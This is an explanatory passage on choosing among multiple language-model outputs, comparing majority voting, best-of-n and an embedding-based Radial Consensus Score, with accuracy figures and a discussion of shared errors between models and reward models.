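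Methods that count matching outputs find no matches when every output is different, as with an advice column or a design document. Majority voting then picks at random, and Majority of the Bests returns the highest-scoring output, as best-of-n does. Best-of-Majority discards every output if its threshold is above 1/N.

*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) offers a partial solution for short answers that express the same meaning in different words. An embedding model turns each final answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The system averages these lists and returns the answer nearest the average. If the answers are "heart attack", "myocardial infarction", "acute MI" and two copies of "stroke", exact matching picks "stroke" with two votes. But if the first three have a similarity of 0.9 to one another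 and 0.3 to "stroke", each has an average similarity of 0.68 to all five answers, including itself, compared with 0.58 for "stroke", so the system returns one of the first three.

This method raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on five sets of problems from 51.6 percent with majority voting to 57.0 percent. Llama3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 53.6 to 56.7 percent, still below the 58.3 percent from a single answer made of the most probable tokens. Weighting the average by the language model's own probabilities raised Llama's accuracy to 60.2 percent. Part of the gain on arithmetic may come from treating "18" and "$18" as the same answer, which a few lines of code could also do. The method compares final answers, so it doesn't solve the problem for long texts.

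Outputs from one language model can share a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35 percent of the time but, because of a common misconception, gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. With 128 outputs, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 90 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method also generally follows the majority when it is wrong.

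A good reward model can correct some of these cases, but only if its errors differ from those of the language model. If both learned the same misconception from similar text, the wrong answer will be common and score well. In the calculation with two equally good signals, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the accuracy of the sum from 92 to 88 percent. A developer can check for this on problems with known answers by measuring how often the most common wrong answer also has the highest score.
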